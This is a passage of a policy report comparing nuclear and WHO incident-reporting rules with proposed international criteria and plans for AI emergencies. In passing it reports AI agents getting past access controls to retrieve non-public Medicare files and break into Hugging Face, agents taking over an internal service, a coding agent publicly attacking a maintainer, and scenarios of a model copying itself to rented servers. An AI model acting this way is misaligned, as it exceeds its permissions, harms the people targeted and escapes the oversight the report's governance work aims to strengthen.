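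That government must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any state that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly supply details such as the cause, the quantity released, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. It only has to send the information it already has, and it adds more as the emergency develops. A rule like this would have removed OpenAI's reason for delaying its warning to Australia.

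The IAEA must immediately relay the first warning to the Convention's parties, its own member states and any other state that may be affected. It passes on further details only to those who ask. Every party must name a contact point that is available at all times, and the IAEA keeps a list of these contacts.

The Convention has little force against a government that stays silent. It gives the IAEA no right to inspect a suspected accident. When a state joins, it can also opt out of having disputes settled by arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

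### Military accidents

The Convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including those in submarines, but does not list nuclear weapons. States "may" report accidents outside the list but are not required to. In 1986 the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France said they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. Leaving weapons out of the reporting requirement probably made it easier for all five to join.

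An explosion at a Russian naval test site on the White Sea on 8 August 2019 showed how weak this promise can be. It killed five employees of Russia's state nuclear company. American officials later said the Russians had been recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the seabed. Russia released few details, and within days four of its stations in the global network that monitors nuclear tests stopped sending data. A missile's reactor might fall under the Convention, but Russia could still argue that no dangerous release had crossed its border.

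### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. They found almost no other radioactive material, which suggested the source was a plant that processes used fuel or makes radioactive sources, rather than a reactor accident. The IAEA asked governments in the region whether anything on their territory could explain the readings, and none reported an accident.

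Scientists traced the cloud by combining the measurements with wind records. In November, about six weeks after the release, France's radiation safety institute placed the likely source between the Volga and the Urals, an area that includes Mayak, a large Russian fuel-processing complex. Russia's weather service confirmed high ruthenium levels near Mayak that month, but the state nuclear company denied that the plant was responsible. In 2019 an international group of scientists led by Olivier Masson concluded that the release had most likely come from Mayak, but Russia has never accepted this finding.

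Russia may not have broken the Convention even if Mayak was the source. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could argue that the release had no safety significance abroad. This defence is weakened because the duty also applies when a release *may* have such significance. The French institute estimated that a release of this size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the site, and in the first hours the operator could hardly have been sure how much would drift across a border.

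Outsiders could therefore detect the ruthenium release and roughly locate it, but they could not make anyone explain it. By contrast, Japan told the IAEA about the emergency at its Fukushima plant within hours of the earthquake in March 2011. It could not have hidden an accident that television crews were filming, and it needed foreign help. Whoever caused the ruthenium release could hope that the cloud would disperse before anyone proved where it came from.

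### Inspectors at Zaporizhzhia

The IAEA has achieved more at Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian plant that Russian troops seized on 4 March 2022. It is Europe's largest nuclear plant, and its six reactors have since shut down but still need electricity to cool their fuel. If the plant released radioactive material, both governments would arguably have to report it, because Ukraine owns the plant and a Russian state company runs it.

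The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, led a team across the front line to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant on 1 September 2022. Inspectors have stayed there ever since, so the agency does not have to wait for Russia's or Ukraine's account of events. The inspectors report on shelling, power cuts and staffing, and by late 2025 the agency had published more than 300 updates on Ukraine's nuclear sites. That autumn the plant lost all its outside power for a month, the tenth complete loss of the war, and the IAEA arranged local ceasefires so that crews could repair the lines.

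The IAEA's mission at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant is probably the best example of an international body coordinating an emergency response between enemies. Both sides had a strong reason to help, since a release of radiation could have contaminated land that each of them held or claimed. The inspectors needed Russia's permission to move around the plant, and Russia sometimes kept them out of the turbine halls and off the reactor roofs. When drones hit the site in April 2024, the inspectors confirmed the damage but did not say who had sent them. Their silence on this frustrates Ukraine, but it has probably helped the IAEA to stay.

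Russia sits on the IAEA's 35-member board, but the agency has still criticised it. On 3 March 2022 the board voted 26 to 2 for a resolution deploring Russia's actions. Only Russia and China voted against, and neither had a veto.

### Four questions and 24 hours

The International Health Regulations cover many more events than the nuclear convention. They bind 196 countries and apply to public health risks from any source, according to the WHO's *International Health Regulations*. Under the current rules, set out in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), countries must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, a new type of human influenza, or SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2002–03. For most other events, officials answer the four questions in Annex 2 and must notify the WHO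 if at least two answers are yes.

The table applies these questions to what was known in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The answers are a reconstruction using the examples in Annex 2.

| Question | Evidence on 31 December 2019 | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Of 27 pneumonia patients, 7 were severely ill | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | The cause was unknown | Yes |
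| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Wuhan had an international airport, but officials said they had found no clear spread between people | Uncertain |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | A similar disease, SARS, had led to travel warnings in 2003 | Yes |

Answering yes to two of the four questions would have been enough to require notifying the WHO. A laboratory report that circulated among Wuhan doctors on 30 December named a SARS coronavirus. The report was wrong about the exact virus, but an official who believed it would have had to notify the WHO without asking the questions.

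National authorities should assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and a state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. Together, these limits allow three days after a report reaches the national level, which excludes any time between a doctor first noticing something and the report getting there. Approval can cause further delay. In Britain, for example, the UKHSA's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires the health department to sign off a notification before it goes to the WHO.

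The WHO can use press reports, laboratory rumours or a message from another country without waiting for the government concerned to notify it, but it must first ask that government to verify them. The government has 24 hours to reply and provide the information it has. If it refuses the WHO's help and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states. The nuclear convention has no equivalent procedure.

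The Director-General, the head of the WHO, decides whether an event is a *public health emergency of international concern*. This is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government and a committee of experts. If the government disagrees after 48 hours, the process continues without its consent. After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues recommendations on matters such as travel and testing. These are not binding and expire after three months unless renewed.

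### The first weeks of COVID-19

| Date | Event | Relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A Wuhan doctor reports unusual pneumonia cases to local authorities | Local staff must report upwards immediately |
| 31 December | Wuhan's health commission publishes a notice, which WHO staff find online | The WHO may use unofficial reports |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for information | China has 24 hours to reply |
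| 3 January | China sends information on 44 patients | The reply is about a day late |
| 11–12 January | Chinese scientists and then the government share the virus's genetic sequence | States must keep sending timely, detailed information |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people | The same duty applies |
| 22–23 January | The WHO's expert committee meets and is divided | The Director-General must consider its advice |
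| 30 January | The Director-General declares an emergency | The decision is the Director-General's |

China's first reply was late, but not unusually late. According to the WHO's regional office for the Americas, 66 per cent of replies to verification requests in 2022 arrived within 24 to 48 hours (PAHO 2023). If Beijing first heard of the outbreak on 30 December, the three-day limit for notification would have expired on 2 January, one day before Beijing sent the patient figures.

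The delays that followed did more harm. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 3 January, more than a week before other countries received the sequence and could design their own tests. China did not confirm that people were infecting one another until 20 January. In the meantime, police reprimanded the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues, and the city reported almost no new cases while Hubei's provincial congress was meeting. A government can therefore nearly meet a notification deadline and still withhold the information other countries most need.

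The WHO also hesitated. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the pandemic in 2021, concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one. China could not have vetoed an earlier declaration, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not need a united committee to make one. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee opposed it.

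### Why governments report outbreaks or hide them

China reported the Wuhan outbreak far more quickly in 2020 than it had reported SARS. The first SARS cases appeared in November 2002, and China did not report them to the WHO until February 2003. Part of the improvement probably came from the 2005 Regulations, but outsiders had also become better at detecting outbreaks. On 31 December 2019, the WHO and several foreign health agencies could read about the Wuhan cases online, so saying nothing would have gained Beijing very little time.

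Foreign scientists still needed China's help to understand the disease, because they had no samples until infected travellers reached other countries. The first such case was confirmed in Thailand on 13 January. Scientists can analyse airborne radioactive material wherever it lands, but they could not study the virus from news reports about pneumonia. AI breaches seem more like the outbreak, since Hugging Face needed OpenAI to confirm the source of the July attack.

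Governments also have a strong economic reason to stay silent. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and Britain suspended flights from the country within two days. Many other countries followed, although the WHO advised against blanket travel bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its good science. The Regulations are supposed to prevent unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but they cannot stop a government from closing its border. If a country reported an AI incident, others could similarly ban its leading company's products.

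### The amendments of 2025

The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's members meet, revised the Regulations after COVID-19. It adopted the changes in June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. They create a higher level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*, for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is likely to, and that calls for rapid coordinated action. They also explicitly require officials to put unexplained clusters of severe respiratory disease through the Annex 2 questions. That description closely fits the Wuhan outbreak, but the government concerned still answers the questions itself.

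The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations bound every member that did not reject them or enter a reservation by 19 July 2025, according to South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries. Most treaties bind only the states that ratify them. An AI body might benefit from the health procedure, because its rules would need frequent changes and one slow parliament could not delay those changes for every other state.

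The drawback is that members can end up under different rules. Eleven countries rejected the amendments, and older versions still apply to them, according to a WHO statement in New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper. The WHO counted 182 of 196 parties under the new text, because three others had rejected an earlier change and so had another year. South Centre attributes the rejections mainly to concerns about sovereignty, but that seems true of only some of them. Austria, for example, promised to withdraw its rejection once its parliament had approved the changes. China accepted the amendments.

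The United States rejected the WHO's pandemic-related changes to global health rules on 18 July 2025 (Reuters, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). The US health department claimed that the WHO could use the changes to order lockdowns. This claim is hard to reconcile with the amended rules, which still define the WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. A government may reasonably worry that these recommendations will create political pressure, but it can still ignore them.

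### The American withdrawal

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026. In a statement quoted in Nicole's *Who Needs WHO?* (2026), Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused it of following an agenda "driven by nations hostile to American interests". President Trump believed the WHO had favoured China in early 2020 by praising China's response while criticising American travel restrictions, according to The Conversation's *How US withdrawal from WHO may affect global health powers* (2026).

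This complaint has some basis. The WHO publicly praised China's openness in January 2020 while some of its officials complained privately that they were getting too little information. The WHO had no power to inspect Wuhan's hospitals, so it had to keep China willing to talk. An AI body without inspectors would face the same pressure to praise the state where an incident began, and a rival could easily see this as bias.

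Money also contributed to the dispute. The United States paid the WHO an average of $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. Unlike American payments to the IMF, these gave the United States no additional votes, since every member has one vote in the World Health Assembly.

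American officials acknowledged that they had not yet replaced the foreign data that could give them early warning of a pandemic. A first test came in May 2026, when hantavirus, which can cause fatal lung disease, broke out on a Dutch cruise ship. The United States brought 18 passengers home and quarantined them without relying on the WHO's response team, according to Deccan Herald's *In its bid adieu to WHO, can United States tackle Hantavirus* (2026). This was a fairly easy test because the virus and the ship's location were already known. An unexplained cluster in a city whose government shares little information would be a much better test of what the United States has lost.

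A state that leaves the WHO need not leave its alarm system, because the Regulations allow states outside the WHO to become parties, as Liechtenstein has. It is less clear how far the older rules still bind the United States, because the Regulations do not specify what happens when a member quits. An AI body could avoid this uncertainty by keeping its warning agreement legally separate from the rest of its work, so that a state that objected to the budget or the choice of director could leave the organisation and still receive warnings.

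The WHO has survived great-power rivalry before. During the Cold War, the United States funded and helped lead its campaign against smallpox, while the Soviet Union supplied large quantities of freeze-dried vaccine. The disease was killing at least 1.5 million people a year when the campaign intensified in 1967, and the WHO declared it eradicated in 1980. This cooperation was easier than reporting an outbreak at home because neither government had to admit a failure in order to take part.

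### Taiwan's exclusion

Taiwan has about 23 million people and its own health service, but it is not a member of the WHO or a party to the International Health Regulations. The WHO gave China's seat to Beijing in 1972. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, when its relations with Beijing were better, and has not been invited since.

When China accepted the 2024 amendments, it declared that they applied to Taiwan and named its own disease control agency as the contact point for the whole country. Formally, an agency in Beijing must now report an outbreak in Taipei, although it has no authority over Taiwan's hospitals and may know little about the outbreak. Taiwan's disease control agency can write to the WHO directly, but it complains that the WHO does not share its reports with other countries.

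Taiwan's exclusion from the WHO has caused delays. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, WHO experts arrived about seven weeks after Taiwan reported its first cases. On 31 December 2019, Taiwan's agency emailed the WHO about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan, mentioned that patients were in isolation and asked for more information. Taiwan later presented the email as a warning that the disease spread between people. The WHO correctly replied that the email contained no such statement, although isolating patients does suggest that doctors feared it. A member state could have pressed the question through official channels. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan that same day and controlled the virus well in 2020, so other countries may have lost more from its exclusion than Taiwan did.

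An AI body that admitted only UN members would also exclude Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The IAEA offers a partial solution. Taiwan lost its place there in the early 1970s too, but inspectors still check its nuclear material under older agreements, one of which includes the United States. Beijing has tolerated this arrangement, which does not require anyone to recognise Taiwan as a state.

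## Deciding when an AI incident is an international emergency, and preparing the response

Health officials use the four questions in Annex 2 to help decide whether to notify the WHO of an outbreak. Governments have no agreed equivalent for AI. The most detailed proposal, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), sets out eight criteria for identifying incidents that one country should not handle alone. Under these criteria, the Medicare breach would probably have led to a warning but not a joint international response.

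Other researchers have planned what should happen after an alarm. Their plans use different methods, but all leave the power to act with national governments and companies.

### Eight criteria and three outcomes

An assessor works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. *Escalate* means mobilising an international response, *alert* means sending information or offering help, and *discard* means taking no international action.

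1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? The assessor discards the case if the answer is a confident no. If the evidence is thin, the case stays open while investigators look for more.
2. Is the system in scope? The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security systems, but this framework exempts nothing, so every case passes.
3. Does the incident require immediate escalation? It does if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also does if a dangerous model's weights have leaked and nobody has confirmed their containment, or if the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.
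4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If it shares a root cause with a recent incident, the assessor adds their harms together. The time limit is about 30 days for a technical cause such as a shared model, 60 days for a similar use such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for a behaviour that appears in several companies' models.
5. Has the incident caused severe harm? The assessor looks for harm in ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms (5a), and rates it on a five-level scale (5b). Level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) in any category leads to escalation.
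6. Is the incident spreading across borders, so that governments must contain it together or warn one another? If so, the assessor escalates it.
7. Has the incident done permanent damage that affects other countries, even if it has stopped spreading? If so, the assessor escalates it.
8. Did the incident reveal a weakness that could cause harm elsewhere? If so, the assessor issues an alert. Otherwise the assessor discards the case.

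Gomez and colleagues chose the criteria from 27 candidates, keeping those that affected the decision, had a precedent in another field and were practical to judge early on. They rejected the intentions of whoever caused the incident, because these are rarely clear at first and because the WHO's alarm works the same way for natural and deliberate outbreaks. They also rejected the time an incident went unnoticed, so the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach would not count in the decision.

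The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) severity scale fills a gap in existing law. The EU's AI Act covers "serious" harm without putting a number on it. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that took a city's hospitals offline for a week and contributed to 20 deaths would fall well short of California's threshold, but an assessor could still rate it as severe on the MIT scale. One drawback is that the harm categories come from a system for sorting incidents afterwards, and a duty officer is unlikely to know within hours whether an influence campaign has damaged democratic norms.

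Permanent damage is also hard to judge early. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four steps: stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, repairing it, and restoring public trust and institutions. They give each step a score, *D*, from 0 (fully recoverable) to 1 (unrecoverable). If someone has poisoned a model's training data, for example, the developer may be able to block the source within hours, so *D* is near 0 for the first step. Repairing the model may require retraining it from scratch, so *D* is much higher for the third. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for that step and every later one.

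The assessor starts with the worst score that fits the evidence and lowers it as more becomes known. This follows 1974 work by economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that keeping options open has a value of its own when damage may be permanent and its size is uncertain. The rule is sensible for rare and grave incidents, but it would produce many false alarms because the worst case looks bad in the first hours of almost any breach.

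### The Medicare breach under the criteria

The table applies the criteria to the public facts of the Medicare breach. "Known" means the answer is clear from the accounts or the framework, and "assumed" means an assessor would have to judge.

| Criterion | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Yes, with high confidence | Known: OpenAI acknowledged that its agent was responsible |
| 2. Scope | In scope | Known: the framework exempts no field |
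| 3. Immediate escalation | No | Assumed: OpenAI was probably able to stop the agent, and no account mentions weapons or leaked weights |
| 4. Pattern | Yes, with the Hugging Face attack | Assumed: agents got past access controls in both cases, but the root causes may differ |
| 5a. Harm category | Yes, probably privacy | Assumed: the agent retrieved non-public files |
| 5b. Severity | Below level 4 | Assumed: OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records |
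| 6. Spread across borders | No | Assumed: the breach was long over |
| 7. Permanent damage abroad | No | Assumed: the files came from an Australian statistics portal |
| 8. Weakness elsewhere | Yes | Known: OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks later |

The outcome is an alert, although six of the nine answers are assumptions. A different answer to criterion 3 could most easily change the outcome. OpenAI could probably have shut the agent down, but for up to 54 days it did not know there was anything to shut down. A strict assessor might decide that a company in this position had not *confirmed* its ability to intervene, and escalate at once. That reading seems too broad, because it would classify nearly every unnoticed breach by an agent as a loss of control.

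Criterion 6 is also debatable. Gomez and colleagues count a gap in information or skills as a reason for countries to coordinate, and Australia depended on OpenAI for an account of what the company's agent had done. Another assessor could reasonably escalate for that reason.

Whether the two breaches count as a pattern depends on their dates. The Hugging Face attack was 30 to 32 days old when OpenAI's security team recorded the other breach on 12 August. That is right at the limit for a shared technical cause but well within the 90 days for a shared behaviour. Even together, the two breaches would probably not reach level 4 on the public evidence.

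An alert would have been enough for Australia. If OpenAI had sent one on 12 August, it would have arrived 29 days before the actual email. But Gomez and colleagues leave institutional responsibilities to later work, so OpenAI could have applied all eight criteria in August, reached the right answer and still waited until September to send the email.

### Testing the criteria on ten cases

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. They also varied details of each, such as the number of countries affected, the data available from the developer or the vulnerability of the victims, to find the point at which the criteria gave a different result.

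| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised images of real people, including minors, at up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news sites that used AI-written articles | Escalate |
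| A Russian-linked network of over 280 websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
| Security researchers got into a database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
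| The Israeli military reportedly used AI systems to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not report violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The Moltbook result supports an alert for Medicare, since both cases involved a real weakness and limited known harm. Discarding two of the cases is harder to defend. The military case was discarded because it tested the exemptions in existing law, but the framework itself exempts no field. In the ricin case, nobody had established whether AI was involved. An uncertain case should stay open under criterion 1, and the suspects' chat records might have answered the question.

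The larger problem was missing definitions. No single event started the ChatGPT case, so it is unclear what a duty officer would have reported or when. If the number of users at risk rose from 500,000 to 600,000 in a month, the model might have become more dangerous, or more people might just be using it. An alarm would need an agreed definition of the harm, continuous measurements and a normal rate to compare them with, but OpenAI has published only occasional snapshots.

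Legal wording causes a similar difficulty. Under the AI Act, one kind of serious incident is an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. An engineer responding overnight cannot make that judgment, which can take a court months of argument. Gomez and Machado recommend agreeing beforehand on measurable substitutes for such wording and rehearsing with real cases to find the terms that nobody can apply.

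Even a well-defined trigger can fail for lack of data. A developer can spot a pattern across its own models but usually not across its competitors'. Pooling the developers' data would help, but would not have exposed the Russian campaigns, which left no signal in any developer's systems. Gomez and colleagues add that developers, who are often the first to see signs of danger, have little incentive to report them.

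The test was good for finding vague rules. It is weak evidence of how often the criteria would miss an emergency or raise a false alarm, because the researchers who wrote the criteria also judged the cases, working from published accounts. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers and recommend exercises with a wider group.

### European reporting deadlines

The EU has the most detailed deadlines for AI developers to report incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets them, and developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta refused. The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm.

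| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer reports to the European Commission's AI Office, sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days after that. According to Gomez and colleagues, a reasonable likelihood that the developer's model was responsible is enough to require a report, and for a death, a suspicion is enough.

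These limits are mostly stricter than the 15 days in California's SB 53, but looser than the 24 hours that governments have to notify the WHO after assessing an outbreak. They allow more time to report a death than a power failure. This makes sense for an emergency, because a disrupted power grid may still be getting worse, and an early report can limit the damage.

Two days is still slow for an attack that spreads in hours. The deadline also runs only from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which gives a company little reason to look hard. In the Medicare case, a five-day limit from 12 August would have required a report by 17 August, assuming the breach counted as serious under the Code. The report would have gone to Brussels, and the deadlines would not have required anyone to pass it on to Canberra.

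### Chatham House's plan

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements now for responding to a future AI crisis. States would settle the scope, main obligations and technical language. They would write each agreement in modules, so that negotiators could choose the parts that fit the crisis, and rely where possible on existing bodies to enforce it. Crossing agreed "red lines" could activate particular steps. For example, evidence that a model was helping someone design a biological weapon could trigger a duty to share threat reports.

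Wilkinson and colleagues' example of early drafting is an American-led text on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, which was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. This is decent evidence that an early draft shortens negotiations. But the amendment took effect only in 2019, and even a much faster treaty would come too late for a crisis lasting days. They also suggest protocols that existing organisations could use without a new agreement among states. One would extend the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. Such protocols seem more useful in an emergency.

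The plan would also give national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises. The institutes already test models under agreements with developers, so they know more about frontier systems than most regulators. They would need more money, staff close to political leaders and a clear place among competing agencies. But some of their access depends on developers' goodwill, and a developer might share less with an institute that could help restrict its product.

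Governments would hold the emergency powers. Once an incident met a condition set in advance, officials could demand data from companies, temporarily restrict a system and open international channels. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts and parliaments to oversee these powers, and they do not want governments to create them during a panic.

The plan also includes technical ways to intervene. A *circuit breaker* interrupts a model when its output meets a dangerous condition, such as solving the main problem that had stopped someone from making a weapon. A *kill switch* shuts down or pauses the whole system. Neither does much about copies that people have already downloaded, and both depend on someone deciding to use them in time. In July, OpenAI's staff shut down the internal software service that the company's agents had taken over, but testing resumed two days later.

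### What WannaCry shows

WannaCry is the closest of Chatham House's three cases to an AI emergency. In May 2017 this ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted over a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service and cost the service about £92 million. The worldwide damage was estimated at around $8 billion.

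Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical reputation helped it coordinate private security firms and public bodies. Warnings still reached some hospitals too late, and a few trusts that had not yet received central advice switched off their own systems as a precaution, which added to the disruption. By that evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by registering a web address written into WannaCry, which shut itself down whenever it could reach that address.

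This supports having a technical centre and a network of experts in place beforehand. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the plan, because no treaty, government power or official kill switch stopped the attack. Luck also mattered a great deal, because a stranger found an off-switch, and an AI agent that can change its methods may not have one. A fix for the underlying flaw had also been available for two months, whereas nobody may know how to fix a misbehaving model.

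Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that WannaCry led to real reforms in Britain but very little new international governance, because no institution had the authority or a prepared procedure. They expect cooperation to work best when a crisis harms all the major powers equally, as in 2008, and worst when governments can blame someone, as with COVID-19. This is discouraging for a body that includes rivals, because each of the 2026 breaches had a named company in a named country behind it. If an American model disabled hospitals in Shanghai, Chinese leaders would have someone to blame from the first day. An agreed procedure would probably be most valuable in such a case, but it would also be hardest to negotiate after the crisis had begun.

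### Planning for crises nobody can predict

A government can prepare thoroughly for the wrong crisis. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* proposes that planners list many different AI crises and look for the abilities that would help in most of them, so that preparation doesn't depend on guessing which crisis is most likely.

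The researchers considered four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a severe scenario to match every combination. This produced 28 scenarios. They selected for variety rather than likelihood because planners tend to focus on the threats that already worry them. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier American planning exercise involved terrorism.

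They then listed 65 government capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as *contain* and *computing power*. A rater judges each capability against each scenario. For example, a rater might judge the ability to cut off rented servers against a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to those servers.

1. Would the scenario create a need for this? Yes, because the model cannot run without computers.
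2. Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? Probably not, because officials would first have to find the servers and the legal authority to act.
3. Would the response fail without it? Probably yes.
4. How effective would it be, from 1 to 3? Perhaps 3, if the officials found every copy.
5. How much harm would it do to others, from 1 to 3? Perhaps 2, because other customers use the same servers.

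These answers are only an illustration. Once planners have real ratings, they can choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes a scenario if it meets a need and is rated at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for harm to others. Its score is the share of scenarios it passes, so a capability that passes 21 of 28 scores 0.75.

In the pilot, the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. All but one of the 13 needed advance preparation. Mobilising institutions and taking joint international action ranked highest under most rules. When the team counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright, the score for mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, while the score for containing a deployed system rose to 0.32, the highest under that rule. Coordination therefore seems to help a little in many crises, while containment is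 decisive in a smaller number. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking just one could ruin the response.

The researchers rightly present these results as a demonstration. They rated the capabilities themselves, and people who study AI governance may be inclined to value coordination. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, without examining what any particular government can do. They don't cover whether a rival state would agree to take part, which matters for an international body. Joint action may be useful in nearly every scenario, but it may not be possible in the worst ones.

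Isaak Mengesha, who conceived that study, similarly recommends in the earlier paper on the coordination gap that developers and governments make commitments in advance, agree on shared protocols and maintain permanent venues for coordination. A cloud company might promise, for example, to suspend any account running a stolen model within an hour of a verified request. Joint promises partly solve the incentive problem Mengesha describes, but they are fragile if companies can revise them. The capability study notes that Anthropic's latest safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals.

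### Who could act, and with whose consent

| Plan | Who acts | How fast | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation criteria | Left to later work | At once under criterion 3, otherwise after the full assessment | Left to later work |
| Chatham House | National governments, advised by safety institutes, and the companies that run the systems | As soon as an incident meets a condition set in advance | National parliaments beforehand, and each state that joins an agreement |
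| Capability-based planning | A lead institution that each government names for each kind of crisis | Within the time the scenario allows | The government concerned |
| Coordination gap | Developers and governments that have made commitments | As fast as they have promised | The participants, in advance |

None of these plans gives allied governments authority over servers in a rival state, and that matters more than the differences between the plans. Suppose a stolen model is running on rented servers in Virginia, Frankfurt and Guizhou. Under Chatham House's plan, the American and German governments could use their emergency powers, with help from a joint team from their safety institutes, but neither government could lawfully switch off the servers in Guizhou. Because the first response teams would come from allied countries, China would at best hear about the problem through a diplomatic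 back-channel.

Mengesha's commitments could help here if China took part. Each government could promise in advance to act within a stated time on verified requests about servers in its territory. No foreign official would enter a Chinese data centre, and Beijing would keep its legal authority. But the promise would achieve little if Beijing doubted a request, so the evidence behind it would need to be strong enough to convince a sceptical rival.

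### False alarms and late alarms

An alarm is worth raising if the damage it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. If *p* is the probability that the emergency is real, *L* the loss that acting would prevent and *C* the cost of acting, governments should act when:

p × L > C

Suppose a real emergency would cause $500 million of avoidable damage. If an alert costs $1 million in staff time, it is worth sending when the probability of a real emergency is above 0.2 per cent. If shutting down a widely used model costs $200 million, that probability should be above 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but the difference between them is a good reason to set a low threshold for warnings and a high one for shutdowns. Having separate "alert" and "escalate" outcomes suits this approach.

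Frequent false alarms also make people stop responding. Suppose assessors review 1,000 incidents a year, of which five are real emergencies. If they catch four of the five and wrongly escalate 5 per cent of the other incidents, they will escalate about 54, of which only four will be real emergencies. After about 50 false alarms, officials might well ignore the next call.

The WHO has made the mistakes of overreacting and of acting too late. It declared swine flu a pandemic in June 2009, but the disease was milder than many had feared. Governments had bought large amounts of vaccine they did not use, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating. In 2014 it waited until 8 August to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000, and a review panel found the delay unjustifiable. The criticism over swine flu may have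 made the WHO more cautious, though it had other reasons to hesitate, including the economic harm a declaration could do to the affected countries.

For AI, late warnings look like the greater danger at present. The 2026 breaches involved long silences but no known false alarm between governments. That could change once reporting becomes routine. False alarms can waste time, and between rivals they can also create suspicion. If Washington wrongly told Beijing that an American model was loose in Chinese power stations, Beijing might take the warning as cover for an attack. A sender can reduce this risk by separating what it has confirmed from what it suspects, much as assessors record their confidence under criterion 1.

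A different danger is that governments often keep emergency powers. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. France ended it almost two years later, after parliament had written several of the powers into ordinary law. A power to inspect the customers of cloud companies could also last, since police and intelligence agencies would soon find other uses for it. Wilkinson and colleagues ask for judicial limits and transparency, but a fixed end date, like the one on the WHO's emergency recommendations, would be a stronger protection.

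Rules written in an emergency can outlast the emergency powers. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many poorer countries had little say in the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis but had to live with them. If a group of allies managed the first AI emergency alone, its temporary procedures could become permanent, and China would have little reason to accept them.

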